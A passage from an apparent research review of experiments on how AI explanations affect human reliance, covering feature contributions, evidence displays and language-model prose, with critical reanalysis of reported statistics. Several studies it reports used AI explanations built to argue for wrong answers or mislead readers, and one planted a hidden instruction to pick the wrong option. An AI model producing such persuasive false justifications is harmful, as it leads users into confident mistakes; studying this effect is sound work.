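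Shafti and colleagues created mismatched explanations by swapping the explanations of two models that predicted pupils' grades, with typical errors of 2.9 and 4.1 grade points. The explanations came from LIME, which makes small changes to a case, runs the model on the altered versions and fits a simpler model to the results. The simpler model's weights are taken as each feature's contribution to the prediction. Some participants saw the contributions for the model that was advising them, some saw those for the other model, and some saw none.

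The 167 participants first made 30 predictions with feedback, so they could learn how good their AI was. They then made another 30 in a two-step design.

| Advice from | Movement toward the advice | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Better model | Larger with no explanation than with a matching one (p < 0.05) | Smaller with a matching explanation than with a mismatched one (p < 0.01) or none (p < 0.05) |
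| Weaker model | Smaller with a mismatched explanation than with a matching one or none (p < 0.0001) | Smaller with a matching explanation than with a mismatched one (p < 0.01) |

No kind of explanation made people change their answers significantly more than they did with no explanation. With the better model, people who saw matching explanations changed their answers less than people who saw none, but ended up closer to the true grade. This would be expected if the explanations helped them decide when to change their answers. Shafti and colleagues write in their discussion that having any explanation gave the AI a "trust bonus", but their own results contradict this.

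The p-values probably overstate the evidence. The researchers averaged the participants' answers for each pupil and then compared the averages across pupils. If a few people in one group tended to change their answers a lot, they would raise that group's average for every pupil, and the test would treat each increase as independent evidence. The researchers also compared final errors without subtracting initial errors, so a group that was better at predicting grades from the start could appear to have benefited from its explanations.

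Experience with the AI may partly explain why these results differ from those of the nutrition app. Users of the app made one set of choices and never learned whether the meal plan worked, so an explanation was almost the only evidence they had of the algorithm's competence. People predicting grades had already seen 30 of the AI's predictions beside the true answers. Explanations should matter less as evidence of competence to people who have seen the AI's record, but none of these experiments tested this by varying experience.

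### Partly wrong explanations

Most real explanations fall somewhere between random and perfect. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much error an explanation can contain before it stops helping people understand an AI. They showed 200 people curves with a highlighted region and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would assign each curve to class A or class B. The AI chose A if a particular stretch of the curve contained a peak and B if it contained a valley, but random peaks and valleys elsewhere made that stretch hard to find without the highlight.

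The researchers moved the highlight sideways so that it overlapped the important stretch completely or partly. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's output for 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap between highlight and important stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so highlights with 70% overlap were almost useless. The important stretch was 30 time points long, so a highlight with 70% overlap was only 9 time points out of place. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive (95% confidence interval from a drop of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7).

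The averages combine people who understood the rule with people who didn't. With perfect highlights, some participants predicted very well while others stayed near chance. If those who understood the rule were right 95% of the time and the rest guessed, an average of 69% would mean only about 42% of people had worked it out. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75% of the predictions right.

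People's ratings of the explanations were related to how well those people predicted the AI only when the highlights were perfect. Users may therefore not notice when a flawed explanation fails to help them. This matters especially for feature contributions, because different methods often disagree about the same prediction, so at least some of them must misdescribe the model. But nobody knows what degree of overlap a typical method corresponds to. Baer and colleagues measured only understanding, so their experiment does not show how partly wrong highlights affect trust or agreement.

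### Learning the wrong lesson

People can read an explanation carefully and still fail to question it. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) note in *Imperfections of XAI* that researchers have studied incorrect advice but neglected incorrect explanations. The few experiments on incorrect explanations mostly found that they do harm.

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) gave people who were identifying birds correct or deliberately misleading explanations. According to Baer and colleagues, the incorrect explanations made participants less accurate, especially non-experts. Cabitza and colleagues found a similar pattern with logic puzzles and written explanations that did not fit the puzzles.

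In *Don't Be Fooled*, an experiment in which 160 people identified architectural styles, incorrect written explanations impaired people's decisions while they worked with the AI, and also their ability to do the task alone afterwards. People seem to have learned wrong rules from the explanations. A drop in accuracy alone could also occur because people stop trusting the AI and reject its good advice, but distrust cannot easily explain mistakes they make when they no longer have the AI.

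People who know little about architecture also have little basis for doubting a confident sentence about a building's windows.

### Wrong advice with wrong reasons

Participants in the next experiment did have the information they needed. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants suited a position, from 0% to 100%. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's rating. Three of the algorithm's ratings were accurate when compared with assessments by six graduate students in organisational psychology. The other three were 40% too low.

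Half of the participants also saw feature contributions, which showed how much each of five details, such as work experience and English skills, affected the algorithm's rating. When the rating was too low, the contributions were too low as well. In one case, the display showed an applicant's final grade and English counting strongly or moderately against them, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers expected people to compare the display with the CV and notice the error.

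They hoped to trigger what they called expectation violation, where the output differs from what the user expected. Participants reported it on a scale from 1 to 5 after each rating. It averaged 3.36 for inaccurate outputs and 2.74 for accurate ones, so people noticed the errors to some extent. Their trust was also lower after inaccurate outputs (2.53 compared with 2.97).

Participants' ratings were 26.9 points away from inaccurate outputs on average, and 14.7 points away from accurate ones. The researchers estimated how much of this 12.3-point difference went through expectation violation. Inaccuracy increased expectation violation by 0.62 points, and each point went with 8.54 points of further deviation from the output:

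effect through expectation violation = 0.62 × 8.54 = 5.3 points

That is about 43% of the difference. However, participants gave their own rating before reporting whether the output was what they expected. Someone who had just disagreed with the algorithm by 40 points would naturally call its output unexpected, so the disagreement may have caused some of the reported surprise. Deviation is also an imperfect measure of whether people noticed errors, because a person who ignored the algorithm completely would still deviate more from its inaccurate outputs, which were further from the truth.

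People who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate outputs (p = 0.006), a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations based on the published correlation of -0.17. Explanations did not increase expectation violation, and they had no clear effect on ratings when the output was accurate. The researchers had not planned this analysis. They report p < 0.001 for the difference in effect between accurate and inaccurate outputs, but their test statistic (F = 7.40) corresponds to about p = 0.007, which is still significant.

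The data only partly support Hunsicker and colleagues' suggestion that having an explanation mattered more than what it contained. Explanations made people feel that they understood the algorithm better (3.04 compared with 2.58 out of 5), but did not make it seem more competent or raise trust ratings, as they should have if people took them as a sign of competence. Participants may instead have believed the bars. A low bar for English gives a specific reason for a low rating, and a participant who does not check the CV again has no reason to question it.

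The lack of an effect on accurate outputs does not show whether the content of the explanations mattered. Those outputs were probably close to what participants already thought, so even a persuasive explanation had little room to bring their ratings closer. Adding a group with empty explanations, such as "The algorithm considered the applicant's English", would help. If these drew people towards inaccurate outputs as strongly as the false bars did, the content of the bars could not be responsible for the effect.

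### Arguments for false claims

Written explanations can give reasons that readers cannot check on the spot. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of such explanations with 589 people. Each person rated 20 true or false news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and could change each rating after seeing an AI's verdict. Some saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw an explanation from GPT-3, an early language model. The verdicts were sometimes wrong, and the explanations for those verdicts argued that they were right.

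| Change in belief (points on the 5-point scale) | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | -1.72 |
| Further change when an explanation supported the wrong label | +0.32 | -0.72 |

The explanations added a little over 40% to the effect of a wrong label, so most of the combined effect came from the label itself. The increase was significant for both false headlines (p = 0.009) and true ones (p = 0.0001). People who reported more trust in AI were more influenced by wrong labels, but trust did not significantly change how much the explanations added to that influence.

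False explanations also moved people's ratings further than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 points for false headlines. This does not necessarily mean they were better arguments, because someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only 1 point after an honest explanation but down by 3 after a false one.

To see whether people followed the reasoning, Danry and colleagues compared explanations that logically supported the AI's verdict with ones that did not. When the AI called a false headline true, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was illogical than if it was logical (p = 0.02). This is consistent with readers noticing the bad logic and discounting the verdict.

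The results for true headlines do not fit that account. If readers had noticed the bad logic, they should have discounted the AI's claim that the headline was false and believed the headline more. The published estimate is that they believed it 0.31 points less, although the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Each of the 28 headlines also had only one false explanation, either logical or illogical, so the headlines with illogical explanations may have been less believable to begin with.

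## Experiments that change how much effort users put into checking

In Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, people rating job applicants could have caught the false bars by rereading the CV, but that takes effort. Whether people make that effort may depend on how long the check takes, when they see the advice and what they would lose by making a mistake. Several experiments vary these conditions.

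### The costs and benefits of checking

Researchers often blame overreliance on mental shortcuts that people can hardly avoid. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat it instead as a choice, though people may not be aware of making it. Their account has four steps:

1. A user who receives advice can do the task alone, check the advice or accept it unchecked.
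2. Doing the task and checking the advice both take effort. Accepting the advice takes almost none, but the user then repeats all of the AI's mistakes.
3. The user weighs these costs and benefits and picks whichever option seems best.
4. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier and a mistake matters enough to the user.

In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when:

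chance that the AI is wrong × cost of a mistake > effort of the easiest reliable check

If the AI is wrong one time in five and a mistake costs the user 50 cents, a perfect check is worth 10 cents. If a mistake costs 1 cent, the same check is worth 0.2 cents, and few people would spend a minute on it.

Explanations often fail to reduce overreliance, possibly because they don't make the AI's answer easier to check. For example, reading an AI's reasons for its answer to a comprehension question can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

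### Paths through a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time, about as often as people in pilot tests found it without help. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

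The first study had 340 participants. The figures below assume that the published estimates are log-odds, which their size suggests.

| Maze size | Odds of following wrong advice without the path, relative to with it | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| 25 × 25 | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| 50 × 50 | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |

The path clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, which were the hardest to solve alone. This fits the account, but the intervals overlap so much that the path may have helped in the smaller mazes too. The smallest mazes left little room for improvement, because even without a path, people followed wrong advice far less often there than in the medium mazes.

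A second study gave the same path in words, such as "left, left, up, right", which was much harder to trace than the highlighted path. With the written path, the odds of following wrong advice were about five times as high as with the highlighted one, and no lower than without an explanation. The researchers recruited the written group separately, so this comparison is not fully randomised.

The reward for a right answer also mattered. In a study of 114 people solving large mazes, each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The odds of following wrong advice were about 2.5 times as high at the lower rate. This is the most direct evidence that people adjust their effort to the stakes, since the same people behaved differently when the pay changed.

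Another 76 people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. People therefore seem to value explanations most when explanations save them the most work.

In the most extreme version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed wrong advice. But a system that can mark its own mistake like this could also have avoided it.

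### What users can verify with each format

Most explanations are less conclusive than a path through a maze. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that explanations improve decisions only when they help users verify the answer. It compares mazes to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Even in a maze, the check is conclusive only when the path is valid, because a path that crosses a wall does not prove that no other path exists.

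Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation made the answer verifiable. In all five where it did, people working with the AI beat both the AI alone and people alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's advice and its confidence also beat both. However, Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves and already knew the results. The first five comparisons also all involved mazes or answering questions, so something else about those tasks could be responsible.

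An explanation's format alone does not determine whether users can verify an answer. In one example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, which settles where he was born. In another, the highlights mark praise in a film review, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

The same test can be applied to the invented loan:

| Format | What the lender can check | What remains uncertain |
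|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions | Whether the details are correct and seem relevant | Whether the model weighed them well |
| Global feature importance | Whether the ranking seems sensible | Everything about this applicant |
| Similar past cases | Whether the borrowers resemble this one | Whether this applicant will act as they did |
| Counterfactual | Whether the change seems a sensible reason to lend | Whether this applicant will repay |
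| Rule | Whether the applicant meets the conditions | Whether the conditions predict default |
| Predicted consequences | Whether the advice has the best figure | Whether the figures are right |
| Written explanation | Any facts it mentions | The conclusion drawn from them |

When feature contributions reveal a wrong credit score, the advice may still be right for other reasons, so the lender has to judge the application from scratch.

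Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the user must find the nearest one. A path to the recommended exit does not show that the other exits are further away, but Fok and Weld expect that showing paths to all three would let the user check. Predicted consequences also cover every option, but a forecast of -$180 is like being told the length of a path without seeing the path.

No explanation lets a user fully verify a loan decision, because repayment also depends on events nobody can foresee. Of two applicants with identical details, one may repay and the other default. Fok and Weld therefore object to calling reliance appropriate only when the advice turns out to be right. They would instead judge reliance by whether the AI was expected to do better than the user. By that standard, a person who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time,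 even in the rare case where it fails.

### Interfaces that make people think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. In one, users saw the AI's advice only if they clicked a button. In another, they gave their own answer first, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds.

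The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They chose which ingredient to remove because it had the most carbohydrates, then picked a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI, right about 75% of the time, suggested substitutes and explained them with estimates of carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. The results for finding the right ingredient to remove were:

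| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed wrong advice | | 64% | 48% |

The think-first designs reduced overreliance (p = 0.003), but people without the AI still did far better on the meals that it got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the designs also had a cost. The AI was wrong on three of every 12 scored meals, so accuracy on the other nine follows from the table:

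advice at once: (56% - 0.25 × 8%) / 0.75 = 72%

think-first designs: (57% - 0.25 × 27%) / 0.75 = 67%

People using the think-first designs therefore did about 5 points worse when the AI was right and 19 points better when it was wrong. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the loss offset most of the gain.

The experiment does not show that people read the explanations more carefully. Everyone who got advice also got an explanation, so the designs may instead have weakened the influence of the advice. For example, people who never clicked the button never saw the advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the results do not show which one works best.

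Participants found the think-first designs more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but these differences were not significant. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so designers who pick an interface by its ratings could choose the one that causes more overreliance.

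Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thought (those with a high need for cognition), but the evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the rate of choosing both the right ingredient and the best substitute rose from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among those with a low need, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase. On finding the ingredient alone, both groups improved by a similar amount, from 8% to 29% for those with a high need and from 9% to 26% for those with a low need.

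### One-step and two-step workflows

Asking users for their own answer before showing the AI's is the easiest of these designs to add to an existing system, and many experiments use it to measure how often people change their answers. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested the design itself with 298 people, who imagined working in a university support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made a prediction for each student and was right about 11 of them. About half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the rest answered first. In each group, about half also saw the three details that best supported the prediction.

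Answering first increased overreliance, raising the odds of agreeing with wrong advice by about 58% (p = 0.001), enough to raise a rate of 50% to 61%. The explanations had no significant effect on overreliance. They had little chance of exposing a mistake, because the researchers chose each prediction in advance and a program then picked details to support it.

The workflow also changed how explanations affected trust. People who answered first reported more trust with explanations than without (3.34 compared with 3.20 out of 5), while people who saw the prediction immediately reported less trust with them (3.09 compared with 3.25). This interaction was significant (p < 0.01), so findings about trust from one workflow may not hold in the other.

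Spillner and colleagues speculate that people who have already worked on a case are more open to a second opinion, but the evidence from other studies is mixed. They cite one experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they answered first, and another in which answering first improved performance. The meal experiment's main result pools three designs, only one of which asked for an answer first, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

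Answering before seeing an AI's advice gives users limited protection against wrong advice. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Participants were about as likely to be misled by wrong advice as helped by right advice. They gave up 94 of their 203 right answers (46%) after wrong advice and corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%) after right advice.

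Chen and colleagues then compared six aids, including text explanations and confidence scores, but the results are hard to use. They tested each aid with only 18 participants, and they attribute an improvement in accuracy to text explanations in the abstract but to visual explanations in the results section.

### How long people look at explanations

People who answer before seeing the AI's prediction can still spend very little time on the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed how long 283 people took to make their final decision in the student task after seeing the AI's prediction. All of them had already given their own answer, and 146 seem to be the same people as in the 2026 paper. Three groups saw feature contributions as highlights, a bar chart or text, and a fourth saw no explanation.

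| | No explanation | Highlights | Bar chart | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the final decision, relative to no explanation | 1 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Odds of switching to the AI's answer, relative to no explanation | 1 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Half of all final decisions took less than 6 seconds. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched more often when it was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%), so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they missed about half of their chances to correct a mistake.

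Participants spent about half as long on the final decision when the AI agreed with their first answer. In one case where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the people who saw it did not follow it. Skimming makes sense on the cost-benefit account, since an explanation seems to offer little to someone who already agrees with the advice. But when the user and the AI make the same mistake, reading the explanation may be the user's only way to catch it.

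Text and bar charts appear much more persuasive than highlights, even though all three were meant to present the same kind of information. The format may not be the cause, because the researchers tested text and bar charts in a later round with a different AI model. Text also takes longer to read. It seemed especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI, who switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. The extra reading time did not make these people much better at judging the advice.

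### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which shows users the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, whereas good decision-makers compare several and look for evidence against each.

Miller illustrates the idea with two friends. Bluster always says what to do and why, while Prudence asks what you are considering and points out its strengths and weaknesses. Only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster. That vote does not show whose advice leads to better decisions, and people may like Prudence less when they are busy. Miller intends the approach for important, infrequent decisions where the user has time. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also notes that this approach takes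 more effort and that users may prefer a simple recommendation.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. They calculated the evidence from each detail of a house as follows:

weight of evidence = log(chance of the detail if the option is right / chance of the detail if the option is wrong)

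In the loan example, suppose 60% of borrowers who default have a credit score this low, compared with 20% of those who repay. The weight of evidence for default is then log(0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.1. A positive weight supports the option, and a negative weight counts against it.

One group saw the AI's recommendation with the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence but not the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices with no recommendation. The AI was right on six of the houses.

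| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Matched the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Difference (points) | 8.3 | 4.5 | 22.3 |
| Average time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Seeing evidence for all options made people much better at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and it took no extra time. They also gave better probability estimates than people who saw a recommendation (p = 0.016). Hiding the recommendation did not produce this benefit by itself. In a follow-up study, people who saw only the evidence for the hidden recommendation often ignored that evidence, apparently because they could not tell which price it supported.

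The approach still fails when the evidence is misleading. The right answer for one house was a high price, but all the evidence favoured a medium price and some of it counted strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. The 375 participants used 20 details about each of four people to estimate the chance that the person earned more than the median income. Their pay depended on their Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated chance and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

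| | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group, which came closest to Miller's proposal, had the worst score. The differences were not significant after Kornowicz corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.154). Without the correction, a standard analysis of variance based on the published averages and standard deviations gives about p = 0.02. The scores were not normally distributed, so this is only a hint that evidence on request did harm. Each person also made only four estimates, so individual scores are unreliable.

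Only 63% of the participants who could request evidence opened both the evidence for and the evidence against in every round. This fits the cost-benefit account, although the bonus of up to £6 was generous for such a short task.

The number of options may also explain why the two experiments disagree. Kornowicz's experiment had only two options, so evidence for one was automatically evidence against the other, and the display amounted to ordinary feature contributions without the final answer. The other experiment had three house prices as options, so showing the evidence for each gave users additional information.

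The AI's accuracy may matter even more. In Le and colleagues' experiment, replacing the recommendation with evidence for all options cost people 6.6 points when the AI was right. It could have gained them at most 20.6 points when the AI was wrong, if everyone who stopped matching its mistakes chose the right price instead. With an AI that is right with probability *a*, the largest possible gain in accuracy is:

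20.6 × (1 - *a*) - 6.6 × *a*

The benefit of withholding the AI's recommendation falls to zero when the AI is right about 76% of the time. Le and colleagues' AI was right half the time, so withholding its recommendation could help considerably. Kornowicz's AI was right on 75% of the cases from which the researcher drew the estimates, so withholding its recommendation could hardly have helped participants there if they had reacted in the same way.

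## Written explanations from language models

Language models usually follow an answer with a paragraph of reasons, even when the user doesn't ask for them, so prose is now the most common kind of explanation. Readers could use the reasons to check the answer, but a model can write equally fluent reasons for a wrong answer, and these may only make the mistake more convincing.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

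Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how explanations and sources affect people's reliance on a language model's answers. They chose 12 factual questions with two possible answers and asked ChatGPT to write a separate explanation for each answer, arguing that it was correct. Then 308 people each answered eight of the questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right on four of them. The assistant's answers came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

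| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Difference (points) | -11.0 | -4.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |

When the language model gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones. The study used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test could answer, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible.

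Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 8.8 points and with wrong answers by 6.7 points, averaged over responses with and without sources. The 95% confidence interval for wrong answers is roughly 2 to 11 points, assuming each answer is independent. People rated the justification for right and wrong answers almost identically (5.52 and 5.51 out of 7, without sources). Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. For wrong answers without sources, 65% wanted to ask one when there was no explanation, compared with 28% when there was.

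Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones (p = 0.002 for the difference in effect). Overall accuracy was highest with sources alone, at 52.6%, compared with 44.5% for the answer only. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted the wrong answers. Irrelevant or invented sources would not protect users in this way.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the assistant was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time and agreed with the wrong answer the other 63%. Those who had sources but didn't open them were right 24.2% of the time, and those who had none were right 19.5% of the time. Participants chose whether to click, so those who opened a source may simply have been more careful.

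Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent (p = 0.002). The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may have made people doubtful.

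Kim and colleagues also say that contradictory explanations led to less overreliance than no explanation, but their figures give little support for this. People agreed with unexplained wrong answers about 73% of the time, only 3.5 points more often than with wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. A contradiction seems to have cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanation without making people more suspicious than they would have been with no explanation.

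In a smaller study by the same team, asking for more explanation did not help much. Sixteen people answered three questions with ChatGPT, then tried them again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step". They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

### Explanations beside the evidence

People may check more often if the evidence is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two evidence documents in the same window as the AI's advice, and participants could click to reveal them. The 208 participants judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. The model was right on half of the claims.

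All three groups saw the AI's verdict and percentage. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another also saw an explanation of what made the model more or less certain. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, and did not have to call a claim true or false.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
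| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Reliance did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.16). All three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, much better than participants did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Easy access to evidence may be the reason, but the researchers could not test this because they did not vary access. Participants could also ask for more research when in doubt, while those in the other experiment had to pick an answer.

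The explanations led readers to open less of the evidence. These readers apparently used the text as a summary, and they judged the verdicts about as well as people who opened more. That saves time if the summary is accurate. The researchers had checked these explanations and edited some of them, so the experiment provides little information about what happens when readers rely on a summary that misreports the model's evidence.

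People who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanations more (correlation 0.26) and the evidence less (-0.29). Warren and colleagues also report that trust correlated positively with using the AI's verdicts across all participants (0.43), but negatively within each of the three groups. The groups differed so little that the two results are unlikely to both be right, so the signs of the group correlations are probably wrong.

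### More agreement without better judgement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* is the clearest case of decisions improving mainly because people agreed with the AI more often. In the study, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The AI combined photographs with technical details such as mileage, and it was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw a written explanation, and some also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the details alone.

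| | Advice only | Separate verdicts | Explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 61.8% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 66.9% |
| Followed right advice | 68% | 72% | 72% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 64% | 60% | 65% |

The paper calls the first row "appropriate reliance", and its rise from 61.8% to 66.9% looks like better judgement. But between the first group and the last, people followed 9.6 points more of the right advice and 8.4 points more of the wrong advice. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the effect on accuracy is:

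0.75 × 9.6 - 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points

With an AI that is right half the time, the same changes in behaviour would add only 0.6 points. Participants in every group would have done better by always following the AI. When they overruled it, they were more than twice as likely to reject good advice as to catch a mistake.

Seeing the separate verdicts affected people's decisions when the verdicts matched but had almost no effect when they conflicted. When both verdicts supported the advice, seeing them raised agreement with correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but lowered the share of mistakes that people caught from 37.5% to 25.0%. The advice was no more likely to be correct when the verdicts matched, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate in both cases. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they were not independent opinions.

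Explanations can also make people worse at telling right advice from wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by more or less persuasive written explanations. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw only the prediction relied on it more when it was right. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Average accuracy did not improve as a result, even though the AI was fairly accurate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, arguments from an assistant that was trying to mislead people shifted their confidence by 39 percentage points, even against correct beliefs they held confidently.

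### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that written explanations helped people catch an AI's mistakes in one task but perhaps not in another. The study tested 100 students on visual puzzles, in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes, and another 80 on logical reasoning questions about short texts from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The students were split into groups of 20, and each student answered ten questions. One puzzle group had no AI, and the other groups got advice from an AI that was right on six of the ten questions.

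| Task | Shown with the advice | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | Written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Explanation by test experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
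| Logic questions | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The paper's first version, from April 2026, took its title from the visual puzzles. It described a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on the AI without reliably making them more accurate. It also reported that the groups differed significantly in how often they recovered from the AI's mistakes (p < 0.001). But the test statistic for this result (50.55) was identical to the one for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error.

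A revised version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reports the same recovery rates of 16.2% and 37.5% (13 and 30 right answers out of 80) but says the differences were not significant (p = 0.055). The gap is large, but each group had only 20 people, so a few unusually careful or careless people could account for much of it.

The comparison also cannot show that explanations suppress people's ability to recover, because it compares explanations with probabilities, not with advice alone. A smaller study in the same paper did compare explanations with advice alone. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the important parts of the image. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and then to 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence rose only when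 they saw the explanation (from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, p = 0.010).

The added confidence therefore did not improve accuracy, as stated in the first version. But when the AI was wrong and had disagreed with the student's first answer, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. This result gives no sign that explanations stopped students from recovering from the AI's wrong advice.

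The logic questions gave a much more favourable result, which stands out beside the other experiments on written explanations:

| Effect of adding a written explanation (points) | Right advice followed | AI's mistakes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, facts, no sources | +11.0 | -4.6 |
| Warren and colleagues, fact-checking | +3.3 | -4.0 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, car prices | +4.7 | -2.3 |
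| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | +26.7 | +20.0 |

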